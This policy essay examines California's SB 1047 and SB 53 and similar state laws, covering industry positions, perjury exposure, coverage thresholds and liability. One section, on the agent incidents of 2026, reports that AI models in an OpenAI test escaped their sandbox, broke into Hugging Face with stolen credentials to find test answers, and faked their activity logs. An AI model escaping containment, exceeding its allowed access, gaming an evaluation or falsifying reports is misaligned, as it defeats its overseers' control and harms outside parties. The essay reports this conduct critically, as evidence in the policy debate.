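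Anthropic took longer to reach this position. In June 2024 Amodei thought SB 1047 came too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety practices. The company then sent legislators a "support if amended" letter, which disappointed safety groups. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state act against a developer before anything had gone wrong. It preferred to let developers write their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a poor plan led to a catastrophe.

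Amodei gave the bill qualified support after the August amendments, but he still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm, the ambiguous role of auditors and the short deadlines for reporting incidents. He expected the burden on companies like Anthropic to be manageable, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, since he thought serious misuse might be one to three years away. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later because the bill relied on disclosure instead of what the company called "prescriptive technical mandates". In December 2025 the company became the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

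Supporters also say that the public is with them. In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times article reporting the poll, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), does not give the exact questions or the sample size. The results show unease about AI companies, but people who feel it may still prefer federal rules to California's. Lovely reported that several statewide polls in 2024 found strong support for SB 1047's provisions, though few voters probably knew much about the bill at the time.

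### The agent incidents of 2026

The event supporters now cite most happened in the summer of 2026, during an OpenAI safety test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking systems, and it confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

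KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part, and agents faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed cases of their own agents gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The incident contradicts the claim that loss of control is science fiction. It also shows that one developer's tests can put other companies at risk, since Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test. But nobody died, the known damage is far below the bills' thresholds for catastrophe, and the incident is not direct evidence about biological weapons.

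It was also an awkward test for SB 53, because a California emergency services official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
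- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three categories clearly did not apply, but the fourth might have, given the faked logs. It excludes behaviour within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads that as covering OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. On a stricter reading, the exclusion would not apply, and the only remaining question would be whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. According to the Assembly committee, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm in response to opponents' concerns.

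Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right about reporting, since the bill's definition of a reportable incident included models acting on their own in ways no user had requested, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the hack. Its risk assessment before release and its ban on dangerous releases would not have stopped an internal test, and its shutdown switch would have helped only if someone had noticed the problem. Yearly audits might have exposed weak monitoring. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made the more cautious claim that the state could have begun setting up mandatory audits.

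The investigation that followed also supports the case for audits. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened, but only for 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal mandate would not have had to accept such terms.

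In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but they also want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

### The charge of regulatory capture

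Opponents attribute the support for these bills to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and devotes much of its attention to the danger of human extinction from AI. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, dismissed a list of groups backing SB 1047 as "EA just doing EA things". The Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement. OpenAI later subpoenaed several safety groups.

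In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and he blamed it for much of the state legislation that he said was damaging startups.

The charge that Anthropic supports regulation to protect itself from startups fits SB 53 poorly. The law's heavier duties apply to Anthropic but not to startups, and Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller firms when it endorsed the bill. A company that wanted protection from newcomers would have asked for a lower threshold, so that the duties covered them too.

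It is more plausible that SB 53 gives Anthropic an advantage over large rivals. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed, so compliance would cost it little, while a competitor that had done less would have to catch up. Anthropic also sells its models partly on a reputation for safety. However, the changes it requested in 2024 would have reduced the state's power over all developers, including Anthropic. When it endorsed SB 53, it asked for more detailed disclosure and adjustable thresholds later, but did not repeat its earlier call for stronger liability. It was also one of the four companies that weakened their promises to pause.

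According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a political group Anthropic backs has given millions to a super PAC supporting Wiener's run for Congress.

Its rivals' positions also suit their businesses. Meta had open-weight releases to protect, and Andreessen Horowitz had investments. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 only after its own models had hacked another company. Since all these firms have a commercial motive, motive is a poor guide to which side is right about the bills.

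In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is only weak evidence that the company is sincere rather than fear-mongering, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every danger. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are more credible because their warnings do not depend on Anthropic's commercial success, though they too are forecasting harms that nobody has yet seen.

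## Whether founders could have gone to prison

The best-known claim about SB 1047 comes from the founders' letter that Y Combinator organised in June 2024. The signatories, roughly 140 AI startups according to Silicon Republic, wrote that people who build AI software "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of it. At that time the bill required developers to certify certain things to the state "under penalty of perjury", which makes it a crime to knowingly certify something false.

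Andreessen Horowitz's introduction to its interview with Midha, published on 19 June, warned that a developer could be jailed for perjury for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the proposed state agency. This warning concerned false statements rather than the failure of foresight described in the founders' letter. Midha did not make that distinction in the interview. He objected to "civil and criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad" and predicted that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance the technology.

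The word "developer" added to the confusion because it usually means a programmer. In the bill it meant whoever created, owned or was responsible for the model, which would nearly always be a company. A company cannot go to jail, so the people at risk were those who signed its certifications.

### What developers had to certify

The perjury clause was in the bill by the spring. An April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), already required a yearly certification of compliance under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), contained three certifications under penalty of perjury:

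- Before training, a developer could claim an exemption from most of the bill's duties if it had reasonable assurance that the model would not have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability". It had to certify the basis for that conclusion.
- Within 30 days of releasing a model, a developer had to certify that it had complied with the bill, and include the methods and results of its capability tests.
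- Every year, a developer without an exemption had to certify its compliance again. It also had to describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might reasonably have, and assess the risk that its safety protocol would not be enough.

Only the yearly certification had to be signed by a specific officer, either the chief technology officer or someone more senior. At a startup, that person could easily be a founder, although few startups train models expensive enough for the bill to cover.

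The bill did create criminal exposure. Its official digest stated that it expanded the crime of perjury. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that this could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars for incarceration. The estimate confirms that officials thought convictions were possible, but it isn't evidence of what conduct would lead to one.

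None of the three certifications required a developer to promise that its model would never be misused. The yearly one instead required the developer to list the dangers it knew about. The exemption came closest to a prediction, because a developer could claim it before the model existed. But a developer with doubts could take on the full duties first, then test the finished model to see whether it qualified. A developer that claimed the exemption through a good-faith error stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements.

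Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted the exemption and its certification (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). It kept the other two certifications, still under penalty of perjury. The committee also required the signing officer to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed and the outside parties relied on.

### What counts as perjury

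Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, a person commits perjury by certifying something under penalty of perjury and wilfully stating as true a material matter that he or she knows to be false. *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, lists what prosecutors must prove for a written certificate. The defendant must have known that the information was false and that the statement was under penalty of perjury, and must have intended to certify falsely. The information must also have been material, and the defendant must have signed the certificate and delivered it to someone, intending it to circulate as true.

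"Material" roughly means important enough to influence a decision. The usual definition suits court cases and legislative hearings, so a judge would have had to adapt it for a compliance certificate. Not realising that the information was important is not a defence.

Other parts of the instruction favour the defendant. Jurors must acquit someone who believed the statement was true, even if that belief was mistaken. They also cannot find a statement false on one witness's testimony alone. Section 126 sets the punishment at up to four years' imprisonment, as the Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* correctly states.

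Section 125, however, treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as a known falsehood. Read alone, it could make many confident mistakes crimes, because people often assert things they believe but do not strictly know.

Courts have read section 125 more narrowly. In *People v. Bass* (1959), the defendant argued that he had relied on what a prescription form showed on its face and had not knowingly sworn to anything false. The California Court of Appeal held that section 125 must be read together with section 118, but it upheld the finding against him because he had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true.

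The California Supreme Court described the required state of mind in *People v. Hagen* (1998), which the legal research service Alexi quotes. A defendant must have made the statement "with the consciousness that he did not know that it was true" and must have meant others to take it as fact, so carelessness alone is not enough.

### Three founders

Suppose a founder certified that her company had reasonable assurance that its model was safe, and believed it, but a year later someone used the model to help make a biological weapon. She would not have committed perjury. Her statement may have been true, since the bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. If it was false, her honest belief would be a complete defence. A California appeals court approved a jury instruction to that effect in 1988 in *People v. Hedgecock*, a case about disclosure forms, according to Alexi's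 *Is a jury properly instructed that a defendant can be found guilty*. A foolish belief is still a defence if it is sincere, though its sincerity is harder to prove. The founder's failure to anticipate misuse is what the Y Combinator letter described, so the letter's claim was false.

Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, offered a more detailed example, which the Chamber of Progress reprinted. A hacker with poor English asks a model to write a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords and attack a wastewater plant. Ball wrote that the model's developers "might be investigated for perjury", and compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. But the developers had certified nothing about that email. Under the 5 June text, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause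 without a covered model, and the ability to write a professional-sounding email would hardly qualify. An attack might lead investigators to review the company's certifications, but they would still need to find a statement the signer knew was false.

A founder would commit perjury if his safety team found that the model gives real help with making a pathogen, and he told them to leave out the failed test and then certified the remaining results as complete. He would know the certificate was false, and a failed safety test is plainly material. Prosecutors would need more than one whistleblower's word, but a test log or an internal message could corroborate it. Adding "in my opinion" to the certificate would not protect him. In *People v. Dixon* (1950), the California Court of Appeal pointed out that if such phrases worked, no careful liar could ever be convicted. Andreessen Horowitz's sentence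 about misrepresenting a model's capabilities describes this founder accurately, as long as "misrepresenting" means doing so knowingly.

The hardest case is a founder who signs without checking. Suppose she certifies, without qualification, that the company has followed its safety protocol, when her staff have skipped half of the tests. If the head of safety had told her that everything was done and she believed it, she is not guilty. But if she knew that she had no idea whether her staff had run the tests, section 125 treats her statement as a known falsehood, and a jury could convict her even though she never knew that they had skipped any.

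This partly supports the opponents, because it means the risk of prison extended beyond people who lie in the ordinary sense to executives who vouch for things they know they have not checked. It does not support the founders' letter, because this offence has nothing to do with predicting misuse. An executive could have avoided it by asking her staff or by writing that she had not verified the point. The committee's June amendment would have made it even harder to sign without checking, because it required the officer to describe how she had verified compliance. If she had done nothing, she would have had to admit it or invent a review, which would be an outright lie.

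Section 125 would have been a bigger problem if the state had required officers to make unqualified statements about things nobody could know. The bill let the new state agency decide the format of the yearly certification, and the agency might have written a form that didn't let officers express doubt. An officer who was unsure whether the company's safeguards were good enough would then have had reason to fear signing it. Such a form would have fit poorly with the rest of the bill, which asked the same officer to assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail. The concern about the drafting was fair, but wording such as "to the best of my knowledge, after reasonable inquiry" would have largely resolved it.

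### How others assessed the claim

Wiener (2024) answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, calling the claim that founders could go to prison "categorically false" and a scare tactic. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", he wrote, and neither are harms from a model or incorrect predictions about its performance. He noted that people also make statements under penalty of perjury on driver's licence applications and tax returns.

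Wiener objected separately to a line in an Andreessen Horowitz interview that said the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model ...". He called it misleading but not false, because it implied that startups were covered and left out that only people who intentionally lied to the government faced criminal liability. Wiener was not neutral, as the bill's author, but he was right that honest mistakes would not bring criminal liability. His description of perjury as "an intentional lie" was a little too narrow, because it excludes a founder who knowingly signs without checking.

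Brookings reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in September 2024. It listed the perjury claim among the four most significant misrepresentations of the bill and said this was not how perjury "would likely work in court", because the defendant must know the statement is false. It did not discuss section 125. It also described the safety protocols themselves as submitted under penalty of perjury, but in both June versions the clause applied to the certifications.

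Brookings added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove, but it gave no figures. Even if such cases are rare, that is limited reassurance to an executive whose model has just contributed to a mass killing, when the pressure to charge somebody would be unusually strong.

Two journalistic assessments were blunter. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported Wiener's rebuttal and described the claim as part of a wider lobbying campaign. *Lies and deception*, which Lovely co-wrote with Transformer, called the founders' claim "flatly untrue" and, like Wiener, criticised Andreessen Horowitz's wording for what it omitted. Both articles openly criticised the campaign against the bill, and neither examined perjury law in detail.

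The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* warned only that the certification system could lead to criminal perjury charges, which was true. Chris Lengerich went further in a comment on an earlier draft of the bill, writing, "If you get your future prediction wrong, you might go to jail." That was wrong for the same reason as the founders' letter. But that draft did set a higher bar for the exemption, requiring developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Fewer developers could honestly have certified that, though those who couldn't could still have declined to claim the exemption.

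The Chamber of Progress correctly said that the bill contained a perjury clause and that perjury can carry four years in prison. But it exaggerated when it claimed that developers had to imagine every conceivable harm and could face perjury charges if they failed. Failing at that impossible task would not be perjury, although falsely certifying success might be. Nothing in the bill supported a more extreme version of the claim, quoted by Brookings, that the new state agency would jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

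In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng raised a concern about vagueness, asking how developers could declare under penalty of perjury that they met requirements that even leading researchers interpret differently. In a perjury trial, vagueness would usually help the defence, because it is hard to prove that someone knew a statement was false when experts disagree about what it means. But a careful officer cannot count on winning a trial, and would probably want expensive legal advice before signing.

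The most serious worry, which Brookings acknowledged, was that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against developers. The bill left civil enforcement to the Attorney General, but perjury is an ordinary felony that California's elected district attorneys can charge. After a disaster, a prosecutor could search the company's internal messages, and in a large company some engineer will probably have voiced doubts. Knowing the outcome, a jury might conclude that the officer who signed the statement had known of the danger. The rules on intent and corroboration would make a conviction difficult, but an investigation alone could be very expensive and frighten investors.

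That risk was a fair reason to draft the certifications narrowly or to use a civil penalty instead. But anyone who signs a document under penalty of perjury faces the same risk, and it does not turn an honest misjudgement into a crime. Brookings distinguished whether criminal liability was appropriate from whether opponents had described it correctly. It thought that intentionally lying about a safety protocol might deserve criminal punishment, given the size of the potential harms.

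### After the clause

Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024, along with several other provisions that the industry disliked, so no court ever interpreted it. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained in SafeSecureAI's overview of the amendments, dated 15 August, that the bill now created no new criminal liability. The certifications became "statements of compliance" to the Attorney General, subject to existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Fortune (2024) described the change as replacing a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one.

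The final text that the California Legislature passed still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign the statement and describe how they had verified compliance. An executive who hid a failed test would still have broken the law, but would no longer have committed perjury by signing. Brookings doubted that the amendment would make much practical difference, since perjury convictions were rare. But removing even a small chance of prison might matter more to the executive signing the statement than the rarity of convictions suggests.

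On the same day as the amendments overview, Lovely reported in The Nation that critics warned founders could be jailed for "innocent paperwork mistakes". This version of the claim is closer to the case of a founder who signs without checking than to that of one who fails to foresee misuse, but it is still wrong, because an innocent mistake is a defence to perjury. In late September the claim was still prominent enough for Brookings to rebut it, two days before Newsom vetoed the bill, which by then no longer mentioned perjury.

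California's later law, SB 53, treats false statements as a civil matter. It prohibits frontier developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

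SB 53's exception is narrower than the defence to perjury because it requires reasonable grounds as well as good faith. A founder who believed an assurance without checking it could lose the exception, even though her belief would have been a defence to perjury. SB 53 therefore covers some careless statements that SB 1047's perjury clause would not have, but the penalty is a civil one for the company, not prison for the person who made the statement. New York's amended RAISE Act also uses civil penalties for false statements.

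## Which companies the laws cover and what they could be sued for

Most of the startups that signed Y Combinator's letter almost certainly could not have afforded to train a model that SB 1047 covered. The final text, in the online archive AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if it met both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. The thresholds were 10^26 operations and $100 million for a newly trained model, and 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered one.

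Later laws kept the compute test but replaced the dollar test with a revenue test. SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all reserve their heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Money from investors is not revenue, so a startup could raise a billion dollars and still have only the lighter duties. Affiliates' revenue does count, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company takes on its parent's revenue, but a venture fund with a minority stake would not normally control the startup.

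### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of reaching the compute threshold depends on how fast a chip is, how much of that speed the training actually uses, and what the chip costs to rent. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose training uses 40% of that speed. Suppose also that renting the chip costs $2 an hour. These are round numbers for illustration, and actual prices vary. The calculation is then:

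- 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million

The developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. The training would cost about $208 million at $3 per chip-hour, or $100 million at $1.44. Below $1.44, a model could meet SB 1047's compute threshold but not be covered by the bill because its training cost less than $100 million.

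A startup that spends $1 million on fine-tuning, at $2 per chip-hour, can buy 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. That is less than 1% of the training threshold and about 2.4% of the fine-tuning threshold. Reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million.

The table applies the same assumptions to five companies. In the last row, the price of computing has fallen by 90%.

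| Company | Operations it pays for | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $1 million fine-tuning another company's frontier model | 7.2 × 10^23 | No duties | No duties |
| Spends $50 million fine-tuning another company's covered model | 3.6 × 10^25 | Full duties | No duties |
| Spends $150 million training its own model; revenue of $20 million | 1.08 × 10^26 | Full duties | Lighter duties |
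| Spends $1 billion training its own model; revenue of $5 billion | 7.2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Heavier duties |
| Spends $20 million training its own model at the lower price; revenue of $20 million | 1.44 × 10^26 | No duties | Lighter duties |

SB 53 does not cover the $50 million fine-tuner because of how it defines a frontier developer. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. Computing power that someone else used to train a model does not count toward the total for a company that downloads it. New York's law also leaves out companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

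Wiener slightly overstated his case when he told the investors that startups "aren't covered by the bill". Few startups spend $150 million on a single training run, but the third company in the table is a startup by most definitions, and SB 1047 would have given it the same duties as Google.

### Whether the bill covered fine-tuning at any cost

In its reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that fine-tuning a model brought a developer under the bill "regardless of training costs". Brookings called this a misunderstanding of a key feature of the bill, caused by misreading the word "developer".

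That verdict is right about the final text but a little harsh on the firm. When Andreessen Horowitz wrote its August letter, the bill set a compute threshold for fine-tuning but no minimum cost, so the claim was literally true. It was still misleading, because most readers would take "regardless of training costs" to mean that the bill covered cheap fine-tuning. On the assumptions above, the compute threshold excluded any fine-tuning that cost less than about $42 million.

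The firm's argument was stronger when applied to future prices. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 42, the startup's $1 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and the August text would have applied to it. Legislators ruled this out later that month by adding a $10 million minimum. Brookings explains that they had already added the $100 million test for training to keep falling prices from bringing smaller companies into the bill.

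Midha doubted that dollar tests would help, because nobody had settled what counts as a training cost. He asked whether a startup should include researchers' salaries, data purchases, human feedback, earlier training runs or the cost of the model it started from. The final text settled most of these questions. It counted only the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Salaries and data purchases therefore did not count, and fine-tuning had its own test. Earlier runs are harder to classify. A failed run that contributed nothing to the finished model probably did not count, but a company that reused part of an earlier model would have needed legal advice.

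### How the laws could still affect startups

SB 1047's dollar test would have protected startups better than the later laws do as computing gets cheaper. If computing became 90% cheaper, the 10^26 operations in the example would cost about $14 million, and a startup with modest funding could become a frontier developer under SB 53. A model that starts below the threshold can also cross it later, because SB 53 counts the developer's subsequent fine-tuning.

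That startup would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Those duties are binding, but SB 1047 would have imposed many more on a covered developer.

Startups also worried that regulators would later widen the laws. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have reset the compute thresholds only with the approval of a nine-member board that included people from industry and the open-source community. The agency could not have lowered the dollar amounts without another law, as the commentator thezvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047*.

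In the worked example, this limit protected companies training new models better than it protected fine-tuners. By lowering the compute thresholds, the agency could have extended coverage only to new models that cost between $100 million and $139 million to train and to companies that spent between $10 million and $42 million on fine-tuning. A startup with a $12 million fine-tuning budget therefore had some reason to worry that the agency would extend coverage to it, but the startup with $1 million did not.

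SB 53 gives regulators less power over its thresholds. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them, but only the legislature can do so. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version set the revenue test at $100 million and would have let the Attorney General redefine who was covered. Legislators raised the test to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power. But they wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

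Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the RAISE Act "as needed", while California's law gives no comparable power to the agency that oversees it. Such a power does not normally let a regulator rewrite a statute's definitions, so new duties for companies the New York law already covers are a more realistic concern than an extension of the law to other companies.

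### Effects through larger developers

A startup with no duties of its own may still depend on a company that has them. Most importantly, SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases might have reduced the supply of open-weight models. A startup that could not download a new model would have had to pay for access or use an older one. Brookings argues that this effect matters only to the extent that ordinary negligence law does not already require similar care. That is fair, but the bill would still have increased the pressure on developers, because the Attorney General could have sued over a release before anyone was hurt. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not ban the release of dangerous models, so this argument against them is much weaker.

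The laws could also affect startups through their contracts with AI developers. A developer worried about misuse might require its customers to identify their own users, keep logs, accept inspections or buy insurance. Large customers can negotiate these terms, but a startup usually has to accept them or find another developer.

SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation of the bill onto someone in exchange for access to a developer's products. OpenAI, for example, could not have made a startup agree to pay OpenAI's penalties. Developers could still have set ordinary conditions on use, so startups could still have faced more paperwork. SB 53 has no such ban, but it creates less liability to shift because its penalties are for a large developer's own documents, statements and broken commitments.

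Midha also complained that the bill made developers responsible for other people's changes to their models, which he compared to blaming a carmaker for a car that its driver had modified. The final text did require developers to consider such changes, but its definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning stayed within the compute limit and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out most cheap fine-tuning, including the startup's $1 million project. Legislators probably did not intend that, and a court might have read the definition differently. The original developer would still have had to test for dangerous modifications and take reasonable care over its own model.

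Two smaller groups also had duties. A startup working as a contractor for a covered developer could not retaliate against employees who told the state about dangers. Companies operating very large computing clusters had to check certain customers' identities, but a cluster would need about 100,000 of the chips in the example to qualify. A cluster operator's penalty could not exceed $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, or $10 million in total for related violations.

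### What compliance would cost

Neither Midha, who called SB 1047 a regressive tax, nor Wiener, in his reply, estimated the size of that tax. Cost estimates for privacy laws or the European Union's AI Act would be a poor substitute, because those laws apply to many ordinary businesses that handle personal data or use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring. Their total costs and costs per company reflect different work from what SB 1047 would have required.

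Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer releasing a new model must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It can put all this in the model card, the technical description that developers commonly publish with a model. Preparing this information should cost little, though a careful company would also need a process for recognising and reporting serious incidents.

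Large developers have to do much more, including writing a safety protocol, assessing risks and reporting regularly. If this work cost a developer $5 million a year, an illustrative figure, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company with these duties. The law's additional cost would be lower for several large developers, because they already did much of this work voluntarily.

SB 1047 could have been harder on a startup that spent heavily before it had customers. For the company in the table with $150 million in training costs and $20 million in revenue, the same $5 million expense would have equaled a quarter of its revenue, though only about 3% of its training costs. The revenue test in the later laws largely fixes this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added that test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

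Annual outside audits are probably the hardest cost to predict, because few firms yet have experience auditing AI safety. The committee's version of California's SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give auditors time to gain that experience, but legislators later dropped the requirement. Illinois does require audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond California and New York. New York and Illinois also charge large developers part of the state's cost of running the law.

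### What negligence law already requires

Founders who opposed SB 1047 often said the bill would introduce liability. Wiener replied in his July 2024 letter that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. This was true of every model, including those far too small for the bill to cover.

The most relevant part of tort law is negligence. The injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused their injury. To prove causation, they must show not only that the model was involved but also that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, and that the connection between the two is not too remote.

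Suppose a startup sells a model that advises technicians on industrial chemicals. It skips its usual tests, the model gives a dangerous instruction, and a technician is hurt. The technician would have a recognisable negligence claim, although the startup could argue that the employer should have checked the advice. A claim would be harder to win if a criminal had used the model to plan an attack. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, especially if the crime was hard to foresee. The criminal might also have found the same information elsewhere.

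Wiener was therefore right that startups already faced liability and that far more people can sue under existing law. But the law is less settled than he implied in his letter. A startup cannot be sure how a court would apply these rules to a general-purpose model, and even a simple rule can lead to expensive lawsuits.

Brookings thought that SB 1047 "largely clarifies what reasonable care means" for frontier developers. The bill listed four considerations for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer with a good record could have used these factors in its defence, but one with weaker precautions than its rivals would have looked careless. The comparison with other developers gives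 some support to Chilson's prediction that companies would copy one another's precautions.

SB 1047 also did more than clarify negligence law. It would have required companies to hire an auditor, build a shutdown switch and send the state an annual statement, which negligence law does not usually require. It would have prohibited a dangerous release in advance, whereas negligence law generally compensates people after an injury.

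Only the Attorney General could have sued for penalties under SB 1047, but the bill preserved people's rights under other laws. In California, breaking a law designed to prevent a particular kind of injury can create a presumption of negligence when that injury occurs, so a victim might have argued that a developer's violation of SB 1047 showed it had been negligent. Wiener did not mention this possibility when he described the bill's liability as "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than existing law.

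SB 53 also preserves other legal remedies. A victim could cite a developer's failure to follow its own safety protocol, though a late report to the state would seldom have caused the injury. The law protects safety staff at every frontier developer, including small ones, from retaliation. Those employees can sue, and if they show that their report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway.

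### When the state can act before harm

According to Brookings, the text of SB 1047 at the time of Wiener's letter let the state sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and legislators narrowed this power only in August, at Anthropic's request. Wiener was therefore inaccurate when he wrote in the letter that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

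Brookings described the final version as allowing suits only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, which is closer to the text but still not quite accurate. The large civil penalties required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but a violation that caused bodily injury to one person or damage to property could have been enough. A separate clause, which did not mention harm, allowed the Attorney General to seek a court order for a violation of the bill.

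If a developer had planned to release a model without completing the required risk assessment, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block the release. If the developer had released the model and nobody was hurt or in imminent danger, the state could not have collected the penalty based on training costs. If the violation had led to an injury, the company in the table that spent $150 million on computing could have faced a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation.

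The state could also have sought damages, although the bill did not specify whose losses they could cover. Under California's Civil Code, punitive damages would have required malice, oppression or fraud, so an honest mistake would not have been enough.

SB 53 allows penalties before any harm occurs, but only against large developers and only for violations involving their own documents, statements, incident reports or safety protocols. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. For the smallest company subject to these penalties, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up.

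Midha's warning that developers risked "financial ruin" is therefore a weak argument against SB 53. It was more plausible for SB 1047, which set no fixed limit on damages. But a disaster large enough to produce ruinous damages under that bill would probably have led to ruinous private lawsuits even without it.

New York and Illinois can also seek penalties before any harm occurs, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York can seek these civil penalties only from large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

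### When an officer is personally liable

SB 1047 placed its civil duties on the developer and did not make the officer who signed the yearly compliance statement pay the company's penalties. SB 53 likewise penalizes large developers and does not mention their officers.

Under ordinary law, an officer who takes part in a wrongful act, or orders someone else to commit it, can still be sued along with the company. A founder is not liable for everything the company does just because they run it.

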